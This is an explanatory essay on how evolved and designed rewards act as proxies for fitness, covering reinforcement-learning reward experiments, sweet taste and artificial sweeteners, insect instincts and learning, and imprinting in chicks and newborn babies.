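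This matters most in the long lives that begin without food. For the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness reward receives −0.01 whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn the way to the boxes. An agent with the best rule spends those steps "playing" with the boxes. It learns where they are, how to get through the gaps in the barriers and how to keep both boxes in use. When food appears, it only has to add eating to what it already does, and its fitness then climbs at a nearly steady rate. The agent with the fitness reward only starts learning about the boxes at that point.

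The best rule also changes how agents forage. Walking from one box to the other takes fewer than ten steps on average, and an open box takes ten steps on average to close, so running back and forth is worthwhile. Agents with the best rule do this, while agents with the fitness reward mostly wait beside one box. Some other rules kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents spent so much time opening boxes that they ate less.

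Singh and colleagues found the same need for balance in their earlier experiment with food in one corner and water in another. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. All 3,240 rules that beat the best fitness reward made thirst unpleasant. Results were best when the penalty for being thirsty was 0.04 per step, and they worsened quickly as the penalty grew or shrank. Under some rules the agents were rarely thirsty but drank at the expense of eating.

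The experimenters chose the box's closing rate so that using both boxes would be advantageous, and they decided which features a reward could depend on. The results therefore show that selection for eating can produce a liking for opening boxes, but not whether animal play arose this way. Evidence from real animals is consistent with the idea. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats chose to explore a new space rather than eat, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Things that animals like only because they predict food lose their appeal when the food stops coming. Exploration keeps its appeal without being paired with food, which suggests that it is a primary reward.

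### Limits on the agent

An agent can collect more food by pursuing something other than food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limitations. An agent that could always work out the best way to achieve its designer's goal would do best by pursuing that goal. A real agent has limited time, memory and foresight, and a well-chosen reward can partly make up for these limits.

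Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. It sometimes needs to look eight steps ahead to find a route. If it can look only three or four steps ahead, a reward for eating gives it no guidance when the worm is further away than that. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently. This reward equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place, so repeating an action immediately earns 0 and returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9.

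The added reward made the bird go round the corridors systematically, and it caught much more food when it could plan a moderate number of steps ahead. In some cases a bird with the better reward did as well as one that could look two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating. The added reward didn't help a bird that could not plan at all, which moved at random whatever its rewards were, or one that could look eight or more steps ahead, which already behaved perfectly.

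In another test the bird had unlimited foresight but could not see the worm until they were on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it caught about one worm every 116,000 steps. It kept returning to places where it had once found food, because its model of the world could not represent that it had just emptied them. A bird that moved at random caught one about every 167 steps. With the best combination of rewards, which gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, the bird caught one every 13 steps. A much more elaborate agent, which kept track of where the worm could still be, caught one every nine.

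### Whether a more capable agent would need fewer proxies

Sorg and colleagues conclude that designed rewards help less as agents approach the ideal. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar result in 2006. If people fully understood the causes and statistics of their world, a desire for as many descendants as possible would do strictly better than desires for food and sex. Without that understanding, people do better if they value the intermediate steps. Samuelson and Swinkels apply this to the fear of snakes, which often persists after someone explains that a particular snake is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake may kill them before they can use what they learned from it.

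The comparison holds the agent fixed and looks for the reward that suits it, which is different from an agent becoming more capable while keeping its rewards. An experiment in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) helps separate the two cases. An agent can eat worms, which are easy to find and worth 0.04 each to its designer, or carry a worm to a pond and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps because the agent has to carry the worm past several barriers without eating it.

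Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths, given a designer who values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, so the best reward makes worms very pleasant and fish very unpleasant, even though the designer prefers fish. From 26,000 steps upwards, the best reward makes fish pleasant and worms unpleasant.

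If the agent whose reward was tuned for 25,000 steps lives longer than that, it keeps eating worms, and the agent with the other reward overtakes it. A proxy therefore suits particular abilities, lifespans and surroundings. As a species became more capable, selection could in principle remove its proxies or replace them with better ones, but only as fast as the relevant genes spread. If a species gains new abilities within a few generations, its members still have the old proxies and can pursue them in ways that selection never tested.

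Ideal foresight is also harder to reach than the corridor experiment suggests. Looking eight steps ahead was enough there because the world had only nine squares and the bird received a signal each time it did something that counted. Animals live in much larger worlds and receive no such signal.

### Rewards that evolve in simulation

Natural selection cannot search through all the rules and pick the winner, as the experimenters did in the boxes experiment. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates 50 agents in a space with scattered food, and no experimenter chooses their rewards. Eating adds energy and moving uses it. An agent with plenty of energy is more likely to have a child, and one with little energy is more likely to die. Each child inherits its parent's rewards for eating and for moving, with small random changes,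 and has to learn everything else from scratch. The rewards start near zero and can range from −10 to 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was positive in almost every agent in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The reward for moving varied more between runs. It became slightly negative in three, as expected if it worked like fatigue, but strongly positive in the other two, even though moving wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement helps newborns, which have not yet found any food to learn from, but becomes a disadvantage later. When they made food much easier to find, the rewards hardly evolved.

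Their strangest result was that in most runs the agents evolved a positive reward for eating poisonous food, which took energy away. Their reward for ordinary food was larger, and apparently this was enough for them to survive. The guarantee about r* applies to the best possible rule, but selection may produce one that is merely good enough and includes some harmful rewards.

Rewards can also encode more complicated knowledge than a liking for food. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) replaced the table of numbers with a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input and produces a reward at each step. They adjusted the network over many lifetimes by calculating how small changes to its rewards would have altered what the agent learned, and so its total score. In one test, the goal was at a hidden location that changed between lifetimes.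 Although nobody had programmed it to encourage exploration, the network learned to reward visits to unexplored places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward returning there. In another test, the values of two objects swapped every 250 rounds. The network began to penalise the agent's settled habit a few rounds before each swap, which made the agent quicker to change.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the same rewards on different agents. Agents still learned useful behaviour from them when the controls for left and right, and for up and down, were reversed, when they had four extra diagonal moves, and when they used a different learning algorithm. Agents that directly copied the behaviour of earlier agents did poorly once the controls were reversed. When nothing changed, one method of copying behaviour did better than the learned rewards, because its agents did not have to learn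 from scratch. This suggests that selection should favour inherited rewards when bodies and surroundings vary, because the rewards remain useful even though they take effect more slowly. An inherited, stereotyped movement works well when bodies and surroundings stay the same.

Work from the past two years examines the assumptions behind these models. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace rewards to the levels of temperature, acidity, salt and so on that a body must maintain, and those levels to evolution. They doubt that a single number can represent an organism's goals. A need with a lethal limit works more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to increase, and an animal that must find food while keeping its risk of death below a threshold may do best by choosing at random whether to forage. No single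 reward that the agent maximises on average can express such a goal. This is a good reason to consider a wider set R than Singh and colleagues did, but it does not restore the case for a reward tied directly to fitness.

Others hope to find a reward that would work in any environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several candidates and how they tend to fail. One candidate rewards an agent for being in places where its actions have many different, predictable effects. An agent with this reward may settle in one small area that offers plenty of options and never leave. Even a general-purpose reward for having options is a proxy for being able to do something worthwhile with them.

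### Sweet taste

Sweetness is a familiar proxy for energy in people, and industry has learned to separate the two. The sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, which sit together on the surface of certain taste cells. When a molecule of the right shape and charge binds to them, the cell signals to the brain, but nothing in the receptor measures the molecule's energy. Table sugar, glucose and fructose bind only weakly, so a ripe fruit tastes sweet but a trace of sugar has no taste.

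The proxy seems to last only where it is useful. Cats eat almost no plants and are indifferent to sugar. Geneticists reported in 2005 that this is because the cat's gene for T1R2 no longer works. Birds lost the same gene long ago. Hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, later regained a taste for sugar through changes to a receptor that detects savoury foods in other animals.

Saccharin, aspartame and sucralose also bind to the human receptor. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, and most of it passes through the body unchanged. A can of ordinary cola supplies around 140 kilocalories, and a can of diet cola supplies about one. In the formula, P has changed and r has stayed the same. Insects that prefer an exaggerated model to the real thing are in a similar position.

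In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn a task to get saccharin solution, even though it reduced no bodily need. This is strong evidence that the taste itself is a primary reward, contrary to the psychologist Clark Hull's view that food is rewarding because it reduces such a need. Singh and colleagues mention similar findings, such as animals eating eagerly when the food does them no apparent good.

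The body can also detect sugar without tasting it. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported in 2008 that mice lacking a protein needed to taste sweetness still came to prefer a spout that gave sugar water to one that gave plain water, but developed no such preference for the artificial sweetener sucralose. Charles Zuker's laboratory found in 2020 that ordinary mice at first drink similar amounts of sugar water and an artificially sweetened drink, but within about two days drink almost nothing but the sugar water. Cells in the gut detect the sugar after the mouse swallows it and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. The mouse then learns which drink came before that signal.

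This later check is probably a proxy too. Mice also learn to prefer drinks containing a modified glucose that gut cells absorb but the body cannot burn, which suggests that the gut responds to the sugar molecule and not to its energy. However, de Araujo's group has evidence that burning glucose also contributes to the reward. The animal has a quick signal in the mouth and a slower, more reliable one in the gut, and it uses the slower one to revise the learned value of particular drinks while still liking sweetness in general.

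The body also responds differently to sugar and its substitutes, but this does not fully correct for the missing energy. In a study of 75 young adults published in 2025, Kathleen Page's group found that a sucralose drink left people hungrier than a sugar drink and increased blood flow in the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, 641 children drank one small can a day for 18 months without knowing whether it contained sugar or a substitute. Children given the sugar-free drink gained about 6.4 kilograms on average, while those given the sugary drink gained about 7.4. If the children had made up for all the missing energy by eating more, the two groups would have gained the same amount.

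## Insects that act on built-in goals with little knowledge of the world

When a mouse drinks sucralose, a signal from its gut helps to correct the one from its tongue. Some inherited behaviour has no such check. A simple stimulus sets off a stereotyped sequence of movements, typical of the species, which then runs its course whether or not it does any good. The founders of ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions, called such a sequence a *fixed action pattern*.

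The textbook example of an inherited action pattern comes from a bird. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose, which nests on the ground, recovers an egg that has rolled away. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the far side of the egg and draws it back to the nest, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping off. When they removed the egg after she had started, she still drew her bill all the way back. The side-to-side movements largely stopped, though, because they depended on the feel of a wobbling egg, so even this behaviour responds partly to touch. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, warn more generally against assuming that an action pattern is rigid because the animal inherited it.

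Insects ought to be the clearest case of goals without knowledge, because many live only a few weeks as adults and their drives work from the start.

### The cricket at the burrow

One story about a wasp has done much to spread this view of insects. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting, without killing it, and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to look around again. When the cricket was moved repeatedly, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled it straight in.

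Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story this way in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to a computer's subroutines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, looked for the observations behind it. Wooldridge had apparently taken the story from a popular work of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which credited the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph also describes an American wasp that did drag her prey straight in after a few trials. Wooldridge left out this second wasp, and he made the story hard to check by leaving out Fabre's name.

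Fabre's own results, from 1879, were mixed. In one colony, the wasps repeated the visit for as long as he kept testing them. In a second colony, wasps of the same species seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it into the burrow. Wasps at a third site behaved like those in the first colony. Fabre rejected evolution and believed instinct was unchanging, and he treated the wasps that broke the routine as exceptions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested one wasp of another species on several days. She broke the routine after about four repeats on two of the days and after seven on the last.

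In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most careful test. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer is right that the popular story misleads, because it presents one outcome as the only one. But it fairly describes the twelve wasps that repeated the visit every time, which is a large share of the 31.

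Neither outcome clearly shows how well the wasp understands what she is doing, since escaping the loop doesn't prove insight and repeating the visit doesn't prove stupidity. She would also escape after a few rounds if her response merely weakened with repetition. Walter Teschner, who studied several species in the 1950s, found that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time kept it from jamming in the tunnel. Parasites are also common around the nests of these wasps, which gives a mother some reason to check a burrow again after an interruption.

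Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the story partly because it was useful to writers with opposing views. Those who thought the human mind was quite unlike an insect's could use it to show the difference, and those who thought the human mind was also a mechanism could use it as a first step in their argument. The story also has the appeal of a trick, because an apparent agent suddenly turns out to be under the experimenter's control.

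### What a sand wasp responds to

Sand wasps of the genus *Ammophila* are better subjects, because mothers in some species return to feed their young. A female *Ammophila pubescens* digs a burrow, puts a paralysed caterpillar in it, lays an egg on the caterpillar and closes the entrance. Two or three days later she opens the nest and inspects it without bringing food. She may then bring more caterpillars, wait, abandon the nest, or empty it and start again.

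Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested which of these steps depend on what came before. On two heaths in Dorset, England, they offered 277 wasps a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow entrance, at the start or the end of one of the steps. The wasps could take the caterpillar or refuse it.

| Step in nesting | Took the caterpillar at the start | Took it at the end |
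|---|---|---|
| Digging the burrow | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying the egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting the nest | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

Only a little over half of the wasps that were about to lay an egg or deliver food took a caterpillar, perhaps because they had already brought one of their own. Before going in for an inspection, nearly all the wasps ignored the caterpillar or dumped it about ten centimetres away, but most took one when they came out, often less than a minute later.

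Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a mother wasp accepts food depends on what she learns inside the nest. Their results fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because the experimenters varied when they offered the caterpillar, not what was in the nest. A wasp with an inherited rule such as "after an inspection, accept prey" would have produced the same results. This is a real possibility because the wasps also switched from refusing to accepting at the digging step, when the new burrow had no larva to inspect.

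Around 1940, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced some nests of a sand wasp with plaster ones that they could open. When they changed the number of caterpillars in a nest before the mother's inspection, the amount of food she brought afterwards matched what she had found, for the rest of that day and even the next. This is good evidence that she takes in information and stores it. But as Livnat (2017) notes in *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, Baerends also found that if the larva and its food were removed after the inspection, the mother still delivered caterpillars to the empty nest.

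The mother checks the nest at one fixed point in the cycle and then acts on what she finds. This usually works, because a larva that is healthy in the morning is unlikely to vanish by the afternoon.

Oi and colleagues also compared gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps from the four steps. Genes linked to learning and memory were more active in the inspecting wasps than in the others, but only four wasps were inspecting, so this result is tentative and needs further study.

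### The order in which a fly cleans itself

Baerends explained how a sand wasp brings in her prey by describing a chain of movements, in which finishing one sets up the next. Fruit flies also groom themselves in a regular order, but a chain is the wrong explanation for it. A fly covered in dust cleans its eyes first, then its antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax, the middle part of the body. In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila*, Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues (2014) worked out how this order comes about.

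Researchers bred flies with a heat-sensitive channel in selected neurons, so that warming the fly switched those neurons on. Warming one strain made the flies clean their heads over and over, even with no dust on them. Other strains cleaned only the abdomen or only the wings. If each movement triggered the next, switching one on and off in a clean fly should have started the next one, but in general it did not.

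Seeds and colleagues then dusted the flies while using heat to switch on one cleaning movement. Flies driven to clean the abdomen still cleaned their heads first, then moved to the abdomen and stayed there, leaving the wings and thorax dirty. Flies driven to clean their heads never cleaned the rest of the body. When the experimenters cooled the flies to end the forced movement, the flies went on to the next dirty part in the usual order. Each movement therefore seems to hold back the ones that come after it, and dust on a body part keeps that part's movement active.

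An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a sequence. Suppose the fly always makes the strongest cleaning movement, and each movement's strength is the amount of dust on that body part multiplied by an inherited sensitivity. The sensitivities are 5 for the eyes, 4 for the antennae, 3 for the abdomen, 2 for the wings and 1 for the thorax, and every part starts with one unit of dust. The fly cleans its eyes first, until their dust falls to 0.8 units and the strength is 5 × 0.8 = 4, the same as for the antennae. It then switches between eyes and antennae until both strengths fall to 3, when it starts cleaning the abdomen too. By the time it first cleans the thorax, the eyes have a fifth of their dust left and the wings have half.

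Real flies also go back to parts they have already started cleaning, as the calculation predicts. Seeds and colleagues simulated this version and another in which each movement directly inhibits those below it. Both gave the right order, so the experiments do not show which one the fly uses. Silencing the neurons that the heat had activated did not stop normal grooming, so other neurons can do the same job.

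The fly ends up clean, and the order is sensible because it cleans its eyes first. But nothing in the model represents a clean fly, or even the order.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Dust on a fly's eye is a very reliable sign that the eye needs cleaning. Other cues are reliable only in the surroundings where the insects evolved. In September 1981, in Dongara, Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles trying to mate with a 375-millilitre beer bottle. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly.

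Gwynne and Rentz found more bottles with beetles on them and then ran a simple test, which they published in 1983. According to the American radio station KUNC (2013), they put four stubbies on open ground where passing males could see them. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. A total of six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the entomologists pulled them off. Elsewhere, another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit into his genitals.

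The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the female's wing cases do, and they were far bigger than any female. Males ignored bottles of other shades. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it has more of the triggering feature than the real thing. The experiment was small, with six males on four bottles, and it did not vary colour, shine, bumps and size separately, so it does not show which mattered most. Rangers in Western Australia have since seen males take an interest in fluorescent orange safety vests, which suggests that the way the surface reflects light matters a lot.

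If a male beetle had a mental representation of a female and used it to steer towards her, he should notice after some minutes that a bottle is not a female. These males had no other information that could make them stop trying to mate. But throughout jewel beetles' history, a big, shiny brown object on the sand was nearly always a female, and a male that stopped to check would probably have lost her to a rival.

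### What insects learn

The beetles fit the expectation that a goal formed early attaches to a simple cue. Other insects fit it less neatly, because they learn a great deal to satisfy drives they were born with.

In an 1863 book about his years in the Amazon, the naturalist Henry Bates described a sand wasp leaving her nest and concluded that she was taking note of the place. *An 'instinct for learning'* (Collett and Hempel de Ibarra, 2023) traces the research that followed. In the best-known proof that wasps learn where their nests are, Tinbergen laid a ring of pine cones around a wasp's nest and moved the ring after she left. When she returned, she searched for the nest in relation to the moved cones.

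On their first few trips, bees, wasps and many ants make learning flights or learning walks, in which they repeatedly turn back to look at the nest. An ant can face the nest without seeing it because it keeps a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. In one experiment, researchers changed the direction of the magnetic field around a desert ant during a learning walk, and the ant turned towards where the nest would have been if the altered field had been the natural one. Bumblebees look back for longer when leaving a flower with a lot of nectar than when leaving one with little.

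Here the genome supplies the movements, and the insect remembers what it finds in its surroundings. Collett and Hempel de Ibarra quote a description of insect learning as "filling in blanks on a pre-printed form". This is a small answer to the access problem. No gene could specify where a particular wasp will dig her nest, but genes can make a wasp turn to face the hole she has just come out of, and what she sees then is the view she needs to find the nest again.

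In 2025 Jeremy Field and colleagues published a study of digger wasps on heathland in Surrey, England. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, a mother can remember up to nine nests at once in bare sand that contains hundreds of other wasps' nests. She feeds her young in order of age and changes the order if one dies. She can also delay the next meal for any of her young that had more food at her first visit. BBC News reported in *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory* that the team does not yet know how the wasps do this.

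Bumblebees can even learn tasks they did not evolve to perform. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017), bees learned to move a ball to a target for a reward, some of them after watching another bee do it. The demonstrator had moved a ball from far away, but the observers used whichever ball was nearest the target, even when it was a different colour, so they had not simply copied the movements they had seen.

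Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, gave bees a harder problem. They first taught them that a blue artificial flower on the floor held sugar, then moved the flower to the ceiling of a chamber too low for flying. To reach it, a bee had to roll a foam ball into a pit under the flower and climb onto the ball. Of 22 bees, 16 did so, according to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, and a few others hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. Some bees also succeeded when barriers hid the flower as they moved the ball.

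According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball. But as Prisco explains in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, the successful group had earlier pushed the ball off the top of the flower to get at the sugar. The two comparison groups, neither of which solved the problem, had never encountered the ball. It is therefore unclear whether the successful bees needed that earlier reward or only needed to get used to the ball. The reward could explain why they pushed the ball, but it doesn't easily explain why they pushed it to the right place when they could not see the flower.

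### Whether a wasp has a goal

To establish that an animal has a goal, a test must show that its behaviour depends on the outcome it expects and on what it believes its actions will cause. Useful behaviour alone is not enough, because the grooming fly keeps itself clean without representing cleanliness.

Psychologists' standard test for the first of these is called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless to the rat away from the lever, for example by pairing it with poison, and put the rat back with the lever but give it no food. If the rat now presses less, it must be using its knowledge of what the lever brings, because pressing has never brought it the devalued food. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, rats pass this test after moderate training and fail it after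 a lot of training, when pressing has become a habit.

Crickets gave a similar result with smells in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*. Thirsty crickets learned in four trials to associate an odour with water. The next day, after drinking their fill, they no longer preferred that odour, although they could still smell and move normally. After much longer training, crickets still preferred the odour even when they were full, so being full does not simply switch off every response connected with water. It seems that, early on, the odour made the crickets expect water. This shows that an insect can represent an outcome, but not that it knows which of its actions would produce the outcome, since a cricket only has to walk towards a smell.

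The hidden-flower experiment is relevant to that second half, but nobody seems to have tested both halves in the same insect. One could let bees learn the ball problem, make the sugar from blue flowers bitter in a different chamber, and then see whether they still roll the ball. If a bee stopped at once, the evidence that it had a goal would be as strong as the evidence for the rat.

Whether the mother wasp pursues a goal depends on which goal is meant. She kept bringing food to a nest that Baerends had emptied, which is evidence against a well-fed larva being her goal. What she finds at an inspection changes how much she brings, and the death of one larva changes which nest she visits next, but a fixed rule applied to stored information could explain both. A fair test would be to let her discover outside her usual inspection that a larva was gone, and see whether she stopped hunting to feed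 it.

Getting a particular caterpillar underground is a better candidate for a goal. Teschner watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope, so the caterpillar slid away each time the wasp let go of it to turn round. After six failures, the wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. We would expect an animal with a goal to find a new way to reach the same result, as she did, though this was one wasp on one occasion.

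The strongest case is the nest's location. Tinbergen's wasp went to where she remembered the nest being, and she was wrong only because he had moved the pine cones she used as landmarks. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that honeybees that researchers catch on their way to food and release somewhere else get their bearings and continue to the original target. These insects represent a place and choose a new route to it when the old one fails. So even a wasp's inherited drive to return can be directed at a place she learned only that morning, much as a duckling's drive to follow settles on whatever it meets soon after hatching.

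## Imprinting: an innate drive that learns its object

A chick can walk within hours of hatching, and it depends on a hen for warmth and protection before it knows what a hen is. It approaches the first conspicuous thing it sees, learns what that thing looks like, and afterwards prefers it to anything else. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*. The British naturalist Douglas Spalding described it in the 1870s, and Konrad Lorenz made it famous some sixty years later with goslings that followed him. Some mammals imprint by smell. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that newborn spiny mice that smell cinnamon or cumin at the right age can go on preferring it for up to ten days.

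A chick inherits a drive to stay close to something but has to learn what that something is, which makes imprinting one of the simplest known cases of binding. Imprinting is also easy to study, because a chick that hatches in a dark incubator has seen nothing until an experimenter shows it something.

### Fifteen minutes with a red box

In a typical experiment, the chick stands in a running wheel and sees a rotating red box or blue cylinder, lit from inside. It runs towards the object without any training, and while it does so it learns the object's appearance. Later the experimenter gives it a choice between the familiar object and a new one and calculates a preference score:

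preference score = 100 × (approach towards the familiar object) / (approach towards both objects)

A chick that turns the wheel 80 times towards the familiar red box and 20 times towards a blue cylinder scores 80. A score near 100 means strong imprinting, and 50 means no preference. A chick that does not move at all also gets 50.

Fifteen minutes with the box or the cylinder produces a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour does not raise the preference score. In an experiment McCabe describes, chicks spent either 15 or 60 minutes with one object, and half of them saw the other object the next day. Seeing the new object weakened the preference for the old one, but less so after the longer training. Sleep also affects the preference. Chicks that could rest in the dark between 5 and 11 hours after training began ended with an average score of about 85. Others had their wheel turned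 at unpredictable moments during those hours and rested in the following six, and they averaged 56.

Chicks do not start out neutral, so experimenters have to choose their objects carefully. Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, kept chicks with a flickering red or blue ball and then tested which colour they preferred. Across both groups, the chicks directed about 64 per cent of their choice to red, and even those raised with blue showed no preference for it. With twelve chicks per group, the test could have missed a modest effect of experience, but it suggests that an inherited liking for red can rival early exposure to another colour.

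### The region that learns and the bias that guides it

In the 1970s, a group around the Cambridge neuroscientist Gabriel Horn looked for where the chick stores what it has learned. They found that one part of the forebrain, now called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), made more RNA, a sign of cells changing, the more a chick had learned about its object. When researchers remove the IMM on both sides before training, the chick does not imprint, though they have found no other change in its behaviour. Stimulating the IMM can also create a preference. Chicks that received electrical pulses there at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for five hours in total, later approached whichever light flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas of the brain did not have this effect.

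Evidence for a separate system came from differences between chicks trained on artificial objects and chicks trained on stuffed birds. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, recounts how Horn and a colleague looked back over several experiments in which they had removed the IMM. Chicks trained on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference, while chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, kept part of theirs. The two groups also differed in other experiments. A toxin that lowers noradrenaline in the brain badly impaired chicks trained on a red box but only mildly impaired those trained on a stuffed hen, and a chick's testosterone level correlated with its preference for the hen but not for the box.

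Mark Johnson and Horn then cut up the skins of stuffed hens, rearranged the pieces, and showed them to chicks raised in the dark. The chicks approached the head and neck if the features were in their natural arrangement. Inexperienced chicks also approach a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Removing the IMM does not abolish this bias, so it must depend on another part of the brain.

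More recent work supports the basic result. In *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (2019), Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues let nine inexperienced chicks run towards either a stuffed fowl or a box covered with pieces of an identical fowl. All nine ran more towards the intact fowl, with an average of 64 per cent of their running directed at it. In a second experiment, the intact fowl activated more cells than the box did in part of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in social behaviour.

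The bias, or *predisposition*, could guide learning in one of two ways. It could act as a filter that lets only hen-like images reach the IMM, or it could turn the chick towards hen-like things, so that the IMM learns about whatever is in view. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, favour the second, simpler arrangement. This fits the finding that, when no hen is present, chicks will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, which a strict filter would prevent.

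The predisposition does not appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but picking them up and putting them in a running wheel is enough to bring it out. McCabe suggests that this mild stress resembles what a chick would feel when it is lost and most needs to find company. Learning can also affect the predisposition. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, note that imprinting on an artificial object goes along with a new preference for the way animals move, although the object moves nothing like an animal.

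### Things that move like animals

Movement is the other main cue. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reviews experiments on what inexperienced chicks prefer to approach. The chicks favour an object that starts moving by itself over one that something else has pushed, and an object that changes speed over one that moves steadily. They also favour objects whose long axis points in the direction of travel, as it does in most animals.

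The best-known of these experiments showed chicks only points of light placed at the joints of a walking hen. Chicks preferred this display to one in which the same points moved rigidly or at random. But they had no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat. The bias seems to be toward the way jointed bodies move, which hens share with the animals that hunt chicks.

Justin Wood found that chicks preferred slowly rotating objects to fast ones, but a later experiment did not replicate this. The preference could have meant that newborn brains seek out slow movement because it helps them work out the shape of things. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, repeated the experiment with chicks that lived for five days between two screens. With a blue cube, the chicks spent 55 per cent of their time near the faster one, which was too close to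 half to count as a preference. With shapes like those in the original study, the figure was 58 per cent, a small but very consistent preference. Lemaire then reduced the frame rate of the videos to match the original, since birds detect flicker that people cannot see, and the chicks still chose the faster objects. The two studies may disagree because of the screens or the breed of chicken. Five days is also long enough for chicks to learn from the displays, so neither study measures an unlearned preference alone.

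### Faces and newborn babies

Johnson later applied the chick results to people. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed that babies are born with a rough specification of a face, perhaps no more than three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth. They called this mechanism Conspec, after "conspecific", a member of the same species. Conspec makes newborns look at faces, and a separate mechanism, Conlern, gradually learns about the faces they see.

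Their main evidence came from 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped board across each baby's view without knowing which pattern was on it. The babies' eyes followed a simple drawn face for 48 degrees, a face with scrambled features for 40 degrees, and a blank outline for 21 degrees. Most psychologists had doubted that newborns prefer faces, because one-month-olds look at a drawn face no longer than at a scrambled one, and a preference appears in such tests only at around two months.

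Morton and Johnson resolved the conflict by testing older babies in both ways. In a chair that slowly turned them away from the picture, five-week-olds kept their eyes on the face longer than on other patterns, but ten-week-olds did not. When the picture stayed in front of them, ten-week-olds looked longest at the face and five-week-olds had no preference. A mechanism that turns the eyes at birth and then fades, and a second that takes over at about two months, would explain both results. A single mechanism that improves with age, or one that fades and returns, would not produce both.

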